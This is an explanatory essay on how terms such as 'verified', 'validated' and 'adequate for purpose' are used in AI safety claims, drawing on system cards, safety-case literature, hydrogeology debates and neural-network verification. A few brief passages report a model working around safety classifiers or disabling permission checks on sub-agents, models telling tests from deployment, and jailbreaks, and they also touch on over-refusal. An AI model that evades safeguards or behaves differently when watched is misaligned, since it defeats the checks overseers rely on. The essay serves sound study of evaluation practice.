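# Words for confidence in AI safety claims: verified, validated, confirmed, assured, adequate for purpose, not falsified

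## What is claimed when an AI system is called safe

A safety claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a statement that the system lacks a dangerous capability, will not behave in a harmful way, or carries no more than a stated risk. Developers make such claims when they release a model, and auditors make them when they review a developer's work. Both use a few terms to describe how much they have shown: verified, validated, confirmed, assured, adequate for purpose, and not falsified. Each term calls for different evidence, so a reader who mistakes one for another can believe much more than the tests support.

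### The documents behind a claim

Most safety claims begin with an evaluation, which is a test or set of tests that measures a capability or behaviour of an AI system. Testers may quiz a chatbot on chemistry, or send it requests for illegal help and count how often it complies. They can do this before or after deployment, which means the system's use outside testing, either by the public or within the developer's company. When the harm that testers looked for does not appear, the outcome is called a null result, and much of the trouble with the six words comes from results of this kind.

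Developers publish their evaluations and conclusions in a report called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and also used outside evaluators' findings when deciding whether to launch.

Such decisions often depend on a threshold, a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. The *International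 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated plans of this general kind in 2025. Most are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. A developer can list results in a system card without such arguments, but the writer of a safety case has to explain why the results support the conclusion.

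Several groups act on these documents. Executives decide whether to release a model. Regulators, according to Lee and colleagues, use a safety case to check compliance before approving a system, and auditors use it to hold a developer accountable from one version to the next. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A hospital or ministry that buys access to a model can rarely repeat the developer's tests. Most of the public will read only a summary or a news story, so a single word such as "validated" may be all they see of the evidence.

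### Five pieces of a safety claim

Lee and colleagues define a claim as a true/false statement about a property of a particular object. "This system is safe" is too vague to be true or false. It becomes a definite claim once its author specifies the property, the system version, the conditions, the limit and the confidence.

An invented example will help. A developer writes 520 test prompts, each of which asks a chat assistant for help with something harmful, and the assistant produces no harmful output in reply to any of them. (The developer, the assistant and the numbers are all made up.) A claim with all five pieces might then read:

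> Version 2.1 of the assistant, in English-language chat with its filters on, produces harmful output in reply to fewer than 6 in 1,000 requests of the kind tested, at 95% confidence.

The property here is the production of harmful output, but specifying it doesn't explain why the assistant behaved well. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of argument that a developer could make. In an inability argument, the system lacks the ability to cause the harm. In a control argument, it has the ability, but something such as a filter prevents its use. In a trustworthiness argument, it has the ability and can be trusted not to use it. The 520 clean replies are consistent with all three arguments, but the arguments fail in different ways. Testers might overturn the inability argument through better elicitation, meaning more effort to bring out what the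 system can do, while a user who finds a way around the filter defeats the control argument.

A version is more specific than a product name. Anthropic takes "snapshots" of a model at various points in training, and it also keeps a "helpful-only" variant with no safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) but different safeguards, so the refusal rate of one can't be used to predict the other's. Lee and colleagues note that many applications run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. After an update, the buyer's safety claim still refers to the old version, which no longer exists.

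The conditions on a safety claim include who uses the system, for what, in which languages, and with which tools and filters. Feakins and colleagues quote a definition of a safety case under which a system is safe only "for a given application in a given operating environment". Test conditions can also make a worrying result less conclusive. Anthropic tested the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns, and its score fell within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the campaigns' targets were simulated people.

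The limit is the rate that an event is claimed to stay below. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launching sub-agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, a million completions would include at most about a hundred such events. Feakins and colleagues take from an existing safety case framework the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Here the limit is zero, and no finite number of tests can establish a rate of zero. Their own objection is that the framework attaches evidence directly to this claim with no argument in between.

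Confidence is the degree of certainty that the evidence justifies. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* starts from the premise that some doubt remains in a typical safety case even when many of its elements are very well supported. Developers often express this doubt in words. Anthropic, for example, holds its judgment on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". A loss of confidence can also change the claim itself. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The 95% in the invented example is narrower, because it accounts for the chance that randomly drawn prompts were unrepresentative of the requests in question but not for doubt about whether the developer really drew them at random from those requests.

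Now take the limit and the confidence out of the invented claim:

> Version 2.1 of the assistant, in English-language chat with its filters on, does not produce harmful output.

This shorter sentence sounds much stronger. It leaves no room for harmful replies, while the full version allowed for almost 6,000 in every million such requests. Also deleting "in English-language chat with its filters on" extends the claim to languages and settings that nobody tested, again without adding a false word.

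### From the test to deployment

Two different statements can follow the invented evaluation. One is the observation that version 2.1 produced no output that the graders judged harmful on these 520 prompts. This has already happened, so there is little to dispute apart from mistakes in the grading. The other is a prediction that the assistant will rarely produce harmful output in deployment, in response to requests that nobody has sent yet.

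To base the prediction on the observation, the developer has to assume that the 520 prompts resemble what users will ask, including users who spend days looking for a weakness. The developer must also assume that the deployed version is the tested one, and that the assistant behaves in use as it did under test. Any of these assumptions may be false. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities. They use "evaluation gap" for the more general problem that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

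Careful writers distinguish saying that no flaw was found from saying that none exists. Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, a jailbreak being an input that gets past a model's safeguards. That describes the result of a search, whereas "Fable 5.1 has no critical jailbreak" would be a claim about every input that anyone might ever try.

Feakins and colleagues think that much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI presents a system as safe to deploy because the developer could not find problems with it. They compare this with aerospace, where engineers do test for bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe because of design decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Their criticism of the inference is fair, but AI developers have less design evidence to offer than aircraft makers.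 As Lee and colleagues point out, nobody engineers a large model line by line to a specification, and developers discover many of its capabilities only after training. Developers can still produce some design evidence. Feakins and colleagues suggest, for instance, changing training to limit a model's capabilities relevant to weapons. Where a developer has little design evidence, the safety claim must rest mostly on tests, so the wording of test results matters more for AI than for aircraft.

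### Where the dispute over words began

Groundwater scientists had a similar argument in the early 1990s about computer models that predict how water and pollutants move underground. Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, argued that such models can only be tested and invalidated, and that their field should stop using the words "validation" and "verification". Andréassian (2022) recounts in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* that the hydrogeologist Ghislain de Marsily and his colleagues replied that checking a model against data not used in calibration increases confidence in it, which is worthwhile even if it cannot give certainty. Andréassian also notes that neither side clearly defined "valid".

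Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in the editorial *Ground-water models*, then moved the argument from scientists to the public. They argued that the word "validated" gives a model an "aura of correctness" for lay readers that many modellers would not claim for it, and that caveats do not help because the public has its own understanding of the word. Experiments can test this claim about readers. The US Geological Survey had already taken the same side. In its *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993), it told staff to write of "model testing" or "history matching" instead. The memorandum added that changing the term does not alter how much confidence is justified, though it may help to convey the right amount.

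Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz gave the fullest statement of the logic a year later, in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (*Science*, 1994). They argued that to verify a statement is to demonstrate its truth, which nobody can do outside a closed system such as a mathematical proof. Models of natural systems are open, because modellers measure rock and water at a limited number of points and must assume the rest. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors within one model can cancel out, so a good match with the data does not show which model is correct. Concluding that a model is true because it matches the data commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If someone promises to stay at home when it rains, finding them at home does not prove that it is raining. The word "validated" might suit a generic computer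 code with no detectable flaws, but it misleads when applied to the results for a particular site, which depend on uncertain inputs. A model can, however, be confirmed, meaning that it gains support from observations that agree with it. This support grows with the number and variety of the observations but is always partial. In a review of five studies that compared groundwater predictions with later events, no model had predicted the future accurately.

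Oreskes and colleagues remarked in passing that the same could no doubt be said of artificial intelligence models. But a groundwater model describes an aquifer, whereas an AI system is itself the thing whose behaviour is in question. The developer's prediction of how the system will behave in deployment is a closer counterpart to the groundwater model. That prediction is open in much the same way, since it depends on users, tools and later changes that the testers can't hold constant or fully foresee.

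The 1994 paper also cites dictionaries, one of which defines "verify" as "to prove the truth of", while "validate" appears there in connection with elections, passports and documents. In ordinary speech the six words have roughly these meanings:

| Word | Everyday meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Someone has checked that it is true | A bank verifies a customer's identity |
| Validated | Someone with authority has made it valid or approved it | An official validates an election result |
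| Confirmed | Someone has made a report or an expectation definite | A hotel confirms a booking |
| Assured | Someone has given their word, or removed a doubt | A builder assures a client that the roof will hold |
| Adequate for purpose | It is good enough for the job in hand | A ladder reaches the gutter |
| Not falsified | Nobody has shown it to be false; also, nobody has forged it | An alibi still stands; the accounts are genuine |

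## What it takes to call a claim verified

"Verified" has at least four meanings in technical writing, and only one of them is the dictionary's "proved true". Oreskes and colleagues used that meaning. They allowed that an algorithm in a computer program, like a mathematical proof, might be verifiable in this sense, because the symbols in both have fixed meanings that don't depend on measurements.

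To engineers, verification is a check that a product meets its written requirements, even if those requirements are wrong. A bolt passes if its diameter matches the drawing, even if the drawing gives the wrong diameter. Computer scientists speak of formal verification when they prove mathematically that a program meets a formal specification, which is a requirement written in logic or mathematics. Auditors and inspectors use the word when someone other than the interested party has done the checking. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in both of these last senses. It calls for mathematical proofs that AI systems are safe, and it also mentions nuclear treaties whose parties can verify that the others are not turning their nuclear activities to military ends. Inspections of nuclear sites are useful for this purpose, but they don't provide mathematical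 proof.

Suppose the developer in the invented example announces that version 2.1 of the assistant is "verified safe". What a reader may conclude depends on which meaning the developer had in mind:

| Sense of "verified" | What must have happened | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to be true | Someone established that no request will ever lead to harmful output | The assistant never produces harmful output |
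| Built to its specification | The developer required no harmful output on the 520 prompts, and version 2.1 met the requirement | Version 2.1 passed this test |
| Formally proved | Someone defined harmful output mathematically and proved that no input in a stated set leads to it | No input in that set leads to harmful output, so defined |
| Checked by an outsider | Another organisation repeated or inspected the test | The result doesn't rest on the developer's word alone |

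An engineer can call an AI assistant "verified" once it passes the developer's own test. Even if no one lies, a hospital's buyer may assume the word means that an outside inspector checked the assistant, and a newspaper reader may assume it means the assistant is safe.

People can also keep calling a claim verified after the check behind it has stopped being a test. Some groundwater modellers divided their data in two, tuned the model on one part, compared it with the other, and called the comparison "verification". Oreskes and colleagues objected that the model usually matched the second part poorly and the modellers then tuned it again, so the supposed verification was only more tuning. A developer who kept adjusting the assistant until it passed on all 520 prompts would also be using the check for tuning.

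### Specification, model and proof

Formal verification begins with a specification. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines the problem as checking whether ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X, where f is a neural network, X is a set of inputs and ψ is a property of the output. A proof has to cover all of X, which may contain more inputs than anyone could test one at a time. The property researchers study most is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an image it labels correctly if it gives the same label to every image within a stated small distance.

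Local robustness is much easier to define mathematically than "recognises cats". *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that formal methods require a precise mathematical definition of correctness, and that anyone who had one would probably not need a neural network.

The proof also needs a model of the thing it is about. For a claim about a network's outputs, the model is the network itself, written as a mathematical function. The developer knows every weight, and so is in a far better position than a groundwater modeller. But the function differs slightly from the running software, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the trouble this caused in an annual contest between verification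 tools. Earlier contests accepted a counterexample, meaning an input that breaks the property, even if it missed the specified limits by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges would have to mark both correct. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, but results very close to the boundary can still depend on the details of the computation.

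Most proofs about networks work by finding bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example in which two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds the results. The sum is 2x₁, so it always lies between −2 and 2. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, passes only a range from each layer to the next. It calculates that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, but ignores how they are related, so it bounds their sum between −4 and 4. The specification "the output stays below 3" is true, but this method could not prove it and would return "unknown". This kind of failure is safe because the method never returns "verified" for a false property.

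Better methods track how each quantity depends on the original inputs, or split the input set into pieces and bound each one separately. Splitting can eventually settle any such question, but the time needed can grow exponentially. For networks built from ReLUs, a common and simple kind of unit, checking robustness is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The tools are also software and can contain mistakes. The 2026 contest awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one.

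Formal verification shows only that the specification holds if the model is right. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates this condition with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover defective transistors or the physical process of landing. According to an analysis Dickson cites, programming faults make up about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even a perfect proof about the software would not reduce the other 80%.

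Dalrymple and colleagues show how the chance of a model error grows with the number of steps. Suppose someone has proved a system safe for n steps relative to a model of the world, and the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Even if the proof is flawless, it guarantees only that the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and about 37% after 1,000.

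### A guarantee in numbers

An attacker can often change an image classifier's answer by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. Randomized smoothing addresses this problem, and it is a good example because its guarantee fits in one line. Others had proposed the technique, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the largest radius it can guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

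Smoothing builds a new classifier out of an existing one. To label an image, it makes many copies, adds random noise to the pixels of each, runs the existing classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p be a lower bound, greater than one half, on the probability that the existing classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label. With two classes, the smoothed classifier returns that same label for every image closer to the original than

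R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the curve below it. For p = 0.99 this point is about 2.33, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius R of about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst case. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to 99% of the noisy copies, the easiest to fool has a straight boundary 2.33 standard deviations from the image, perpendicular to the direction of the attack. Moving the image by R puts it on that boundary, with half of its noisy copies on each side, so the label can flip. After any smaller move, the winning label still has a majority.

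Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They set the calculation so that it had at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large. For the lower bound to reach 0.99, about 99,100 of the copies must receive the winning label. The claim for a single image is then:

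> With 99.9% confidence, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to this image and to every image within a distance of 1.16.

No attack within the certified radius can change the label, but the label may already be wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 labelled only 57% of unaltered images correctly. For 37% of images, the label was correct and the certified radius was at least 1. A mislabelled image can also have a large certified radius, which means the classifier provably gives the same wrong label to every altered version within that radius.

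The guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of change either. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can alter so many pixels that the result lies far beyond R, although a person would barely notice. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the existing classifier if a developer deploys it without the noise.

### How large a network anyone can verify

As of 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods had not been shown to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values that a network computes. The tools have improved since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks. The 2026 contest had 13 tools. Its benchmarks included ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, whose specifications concern physical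 quantities. They also included a vision transformer and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights.

A figure like 138 million can be misleading, though. A task in the contest may cover only a single image and others within a small distance of it, and a tool that runs out of time on a task scores nothing for it. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

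Vorobyov and Ilyushin have calculated robustness bounds for a network with more than a billion weights, using about 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor, or half that on each of two. But this network had only one hidden layer, and the experiment tested memory use. Their complete proof was for a much more ordinary image classifier from a 2024 contest benchmark. When they divided the work between processors in a way that required interval bounds partway through, the results changed more for deeper networks, by between 2 and 6 units for four-layer networks and by 750 or more for a six-layer one. The bounds were still correct, but too loose to prove much.

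For the large language models behind chat assistants, verification is still a research aim. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) is subtitled *Towards the Verification of Large Language Models*. A tool that could handle such a model would still need a specification, and people mainly want to know whether a chat assistant will do harm, rather than whether tiny changes to the input leave its output unchanged.

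### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs about a system's outputs to cover the effects of those outputs. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

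Their case begins with the weakness of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their case also draws on the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

They acknowledge that the specification is hard to write. One of their examples, a chatbot that never gives harmful advice, is close to the invented one. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model, and people disagree about borderline cases of harm. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. A measurable substitute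 for harm might work in normal situations but stop matching actual harm once a system starts to optimise for the substitute.

Dickson thinks these difficulties rule out proofs of safety against the threats that matter most. Proofs work on symbols, and nobody has a complete symbolic description of a human body or a society. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a person over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the biology required to a thousand years of progress. Misinformation may be even harder to rule out. A chatbot's reply could end up in a speech or a stranger's email, so a modeller can't tell whose mind to model, and even a true statement can mislead out of context.

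The proponents reply that the guarantee need not be absolute. Martinez Suñe points out, in answer to Dickson, that the specification may include probabilities of harm, so the approach does not require a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could contain a set of possible human behaviours, without predicting which will occur, and the verifier could check the specification against every one. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the proposal, asked how anyone would draw up such a set for human psychology. The proof won't cover any way of manipulating people that the set omits, but if the set includes everything a person might conceivably do, hardly any advice will pass verification.

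Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would itself be evidence that accurate world models are possible. This seems hasty, because a system can plan well with a model that is usually right, while a guarantee needs a known limit on the model's errors. They argue more convincingly that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This matters because a regulator can challenge an assumption only if the developer has written it down.

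The proposal looks most practical where the specification is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, describes a toy case in which software extracted the algorithm a network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it as ordinary code, which could then be proved to add any numbers correctly. A narrow specification also limits what the proof establishes, so a synthesiser that provably cannot make any pathogen on a list may still make one that nobody thought to include.

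### The sentence that "verified" supports

A writer who uses the word in its formal sense should be able to fill in the blanks here:

> If [this model of the system and its surroundings] is right, then [this specification] holds for every input in [this set].

The developer of the invented assistant cannot call its claim verified. People graded the 520 replies, and nobody wrote a definition of harmful output precise enough to use in a proof. The developer also never defined the full set of requests the claim is meant to cover, and has no argument that extends the result from the tested prompts to the rest. More testing would not provide that argument, because 520,000 clean replies would still be evidence only about those replies. Cohen and colleagues also relied on a finite sample, but they drew the noise themselves from a known distribution, and a theorem extended the result to every image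 within the radius.

The developer could verify a narrower claim, such as that the filter's code blocks every reply containing a phrase from a fixed list. For the evaluation, the developer can only report what the graders found. If another organisation repeated the test, the developer can name that organisation and say what it did.

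## What validated and adequate for purpose commit a writer to

To validate a system is to confirm with objective evidence that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. This definition comes from ISO 9000, the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) standard vocabulary for quality management. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) repeats it in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Because the definition doesn't require a proof, a developer who has none can still call a system "validated".

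A writer who calls something "validated" also has to say what use it was validated for. A thermometer validated for fevers, for example, may be useless in an oven. An engineer can verify a bolt by measuring it against the drawing, but validating it requires finding out whether it holds up the shelf, and the result applies only to shelves of that kind.

Many readers will take "validated" to mean "correct", as Bredehoeft and Konikow feared when they wrote of an aura of correctness. Some specialists use the word in a sense close to this. *Policy models for preventative interventions in cardiometabolic diseases*, a review of models used in health policy, describes validation as evaluating whether a model accurately represents the system it simulates and whether its outputs are a sound basis for decisions. The second criterion leaves room for a particular use, but the first is about accuracy in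 general.

Suppose the developer in the invented example announces that version 2.1 of the assistant is "validated". The developer has some objective evidence, namely 520 replies that the graders judged harmless. The announcement doesn't state the intended use or the requirements, so under the ISO definition nobody can tell whether it is true.

### Keeping the word or replacing it

In *Testing ecological models*, the ecologist Edward Rykiel (1996) answered the 1994 paper in which Oreskes and colleagues rejected "validated" and accepted "confirmed". He thought modellers could keep "validated" if they stated the model's purpose, the performance criteria and the context before testing it. He used the word to mean that a model is acceptable for its intended use, "not that it embodies any absolute truth". If the context changes, the modeller must validate the model again, although the first validation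 still holds for the original context. Rykiel also pointed out that his dictionary gave "confirm", "validate" and "verify" as synonyms, so an ordinary reader had no reason to find "confirmed" more modest.

On this view, a model that fails a test can still be used. The modeller can restrict it to the conditions in which it passes, a process Rykiel calls qualification. Similarly, if an AI assistant passes its tests in English but fails them in other languages, its developer could offer it only in English.

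Two years later, Oreskes (1998), in *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models*, proposed replacing "validation" with "evaluation". Regulators were increasingly asking scientists to attest that the models behind public policy made reliable predictions. She argued that nobody can demonstrate this for a model of a complex natural system before it is used. She conceded that new vocabulary would not remove the uncertainty, but added that "calling a model validated does not make it valid". "Evaluation" also allows for a bad result, whereas few people would speak of a validation that the model failed.

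Her term, "evaluation", caught on in some fields. The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) calls it the contemporary term, after earlier attempts with "history matching" and "quality assurance", and notes that some of the older terms imply a one-time approval. But writers who adopt "evaluation" may still use "validation". *Modelling Exposure by Spraying Activities*, a review of models that estimate people's exposure to sprays, adopts "evaluation" because no set of experiments could cover every situation. In the same passage, it says that validation is necessary and lists "external validation" as one part of an evaluation.

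Rykiel's defence of "validated" works only if modellers state their criteria, and he called failure to do so the most common problem with ecological and environmental models. *Wrong, but Useful*, a study of how infectious disease modellers write about uncertainty, describes modellers who compared predicted with observed events but did not say what result would have counted against the model. They took agreement as evidence of success and blamed mismatches on things like under-reported cases. Rykiel's definition is workable, but Oreskes better understood how people would use the word.

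Neither proposal fits a general-purpose AI model very well. People use the same chat assistant to write code, draft letters and ask about a rash, and they find new uses after its release. The developer could choose ten uses and validate the assistant for each, but "validated" would then apply only to those ten. Naming "general use" as the purpose doesn't help, because the developer would need criteria suited to every user and setting. A hospital that wants the assistant to summarise patients' notes has a specific use, so it can write requirements and test the assistant against them on its own notes. The buyer may therefore be better placed than the developer to validate a general-purpose model, at least until the developer updates it.

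"Evaluated" has the opposite weakness. It is true of nearly every model that a large developer releases. A reader who learns that a developer evaluated an assistant for harmful output doesn't know how the assistant did. The developer still needs a way to say whether the result was good enough, and for what.

### Adequate for whom, and for what

Parker (2020), a philosopher of science, argues in *Model Evaluation* that even "confirmed" is the wrong word for a whole model. Modellers usually know from the outset that some of a model's assumptions are false, because they simplified on purpose. Calling such a model confirmed can lead people to trust results that its simplifications make unreliable. Parker suggests testing the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

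"Adequate for purpose" can describe a single use of a model or a type of use. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. For example, a climate scientist might use a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and get the right answer. The model was adequate on that occasion, even if the same method would often fail on other questions about the climate. A model is adequate for a type of use if such uses are very likely to achieve the purpose. Safety claims about deployment need this second meaning because they cover requests users have not yet sent.

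A type of use specifies what is being modelled, for what purpose, by whom, by what method and in what circumstances. Parker's example is a computer model of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane brings to a coast. Its purpose is to predict whether the surge at certain places will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. The users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center who follow a set method, in circumstances that include working computers and a climate like today's. The model must suit the coast, the forecasters, their method and their circumstances all at once. A model with very accurate equations can still be inadequate for explaining something if its users can't understand the equations.

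The user matters just as much for a chat assistant. A table of drug doses may help a pharmacist but endanger a parent who misreads it. If a developer calls the assistant "adequate for medical questions", a reader needs to know which users the developer had in mind.

Parker lets the required likelihood of success vary with the importance of the purpose. In a direct test, the evaluator tries the model in a sample of the uses in question. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the sample and on whether it is random or unusually easy or hard. Sometimes a direct test is out of the question, as when it would mean waiting for a breach at a nuclear reactor to learn whether a model predicts the spread of radioactive material. Scientists can instead test the model on other materials in other places, but if the land there is flatter than the land around the reactor, success gives only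 weak support.

The 520 prompts are closer to this indirect kind of test, since the developer wrote them, and they may be the flat land.

### Ranking two assistants, or releasing one

Parker's definitions apply to tools in general, and an evaluation is a tool for making decisions. The same results can be adequate for one decision and inadequate for another.

Suppose a school has to choose between version 2.1 and a competitor's assistant. The school runs the same 520 prompts on the competitor, with the same graders, and finds 13 harmful replies against none for version 2.1. If the two assistants were equally likely to fail, each prompt on which exactly one of them failed would be like a coin toss. Thirteen tosses all land the same way about once in 4,096 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. (This assumes 13 separate failures. If the 13 prompts were rewordings of a single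 request, they would count for little more than one toss.)

The ranking can still be right even if the test has quite serious faults. If the graders are lenient, or the prompts are easier than what pupils will try, both assistants look safer than they are, but version 2.1 may well still be the safer of the two.

Now suppose the developer has to decide whether to release version 2.1 to the public. In the school's ranking, faults in the test applied to both assistants, but this decision depends on the estimated rate itself, which is too low if the graders overlook a subtle kind of harm or the prompts are too easy. The developer also needs a maximum acceptable rate to compare it with. The full claim in the invented example allows for almost 6 harmful replies per 1,000 requests of the kind tested. A developer might accept that for rude jokes, but hardly for working instructions to make a nerve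 agent. The 520 prompts are probably inadequate for deciding on a public release, although they were adequate for the school's ranking.

Test results can also show that two assistants are adequate for a purpose without showing which is better. Suppose the competitor's assistant also gives no harmful replies in the test. The school then has no basis for ranking the two. But a small company might want an assistant for its own staff, whose requests resemble the test prompts, and might require a rate of harmful replies below 1 in 100. The same results could show that both assistants meet that requirement.

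An assistant that answered every message with "I can't help with that" would also pass on all 520 prompts and beat the competitor in the school's ranking, even though it would be useless in the classroom.

### Whether the test measures what its name says

That assistant raises a doubt about the test rather than the system. Writers use "valid" for both, and a claim that a developer used a validated benchmark (a standard set of test tasks with a scoring method) can easily turn into a claim that the developer validated the model. But a system can fail a valid test or pass an invalid one. Rykiel recalls a case in which modellers spent two months re-examining a model that had disagreed with the data, then found that they had misinterpreted the data.

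Psychologists developed construct validity for tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define it for AI as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon the benchmark is meant to measure. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which they consider generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems. They find it less clear whether GSM8K measures "logical reasoning". Models also did markedly worse on new questions of the same sort, which suggests that some of the originals were in their training data.

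Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers deal with such problems. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then chose and reviewed 445. Each expert recorded how the paper defined its phenomenon, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

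About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions, including that of "harmlessness", were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and that count includes papers whose writers merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so many published rankings may be based on differences that chance could explain.

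These figures are approximate. Two experts reviewed the same paper in only 46 cases, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so the percentages don't describe developers' own safety tests.

Counting what papers report can't show whether their benchmarks work. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight that gave unreliable or barely distinguishable scores, and grouped the rest by what each was meant to measure. Two benchmarks that both measure refusal of harmful requests should rank the models in roughly the same order. But within the groups labelled refusal, safety detection and bias, the rankings often had little in common, and some pairs of benchmarks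 tended to rank the models in opposite orders.

Two benchmarks agreed more closely when they shared a format, and this effect was about twice as strong as that of measuring the same concept. Using a language model as the judge made a particularly large difference to scores. Models that did well on refusal (an assistant that refuses everything is the extreme case) also tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which count how often a model turns down harmless requests.

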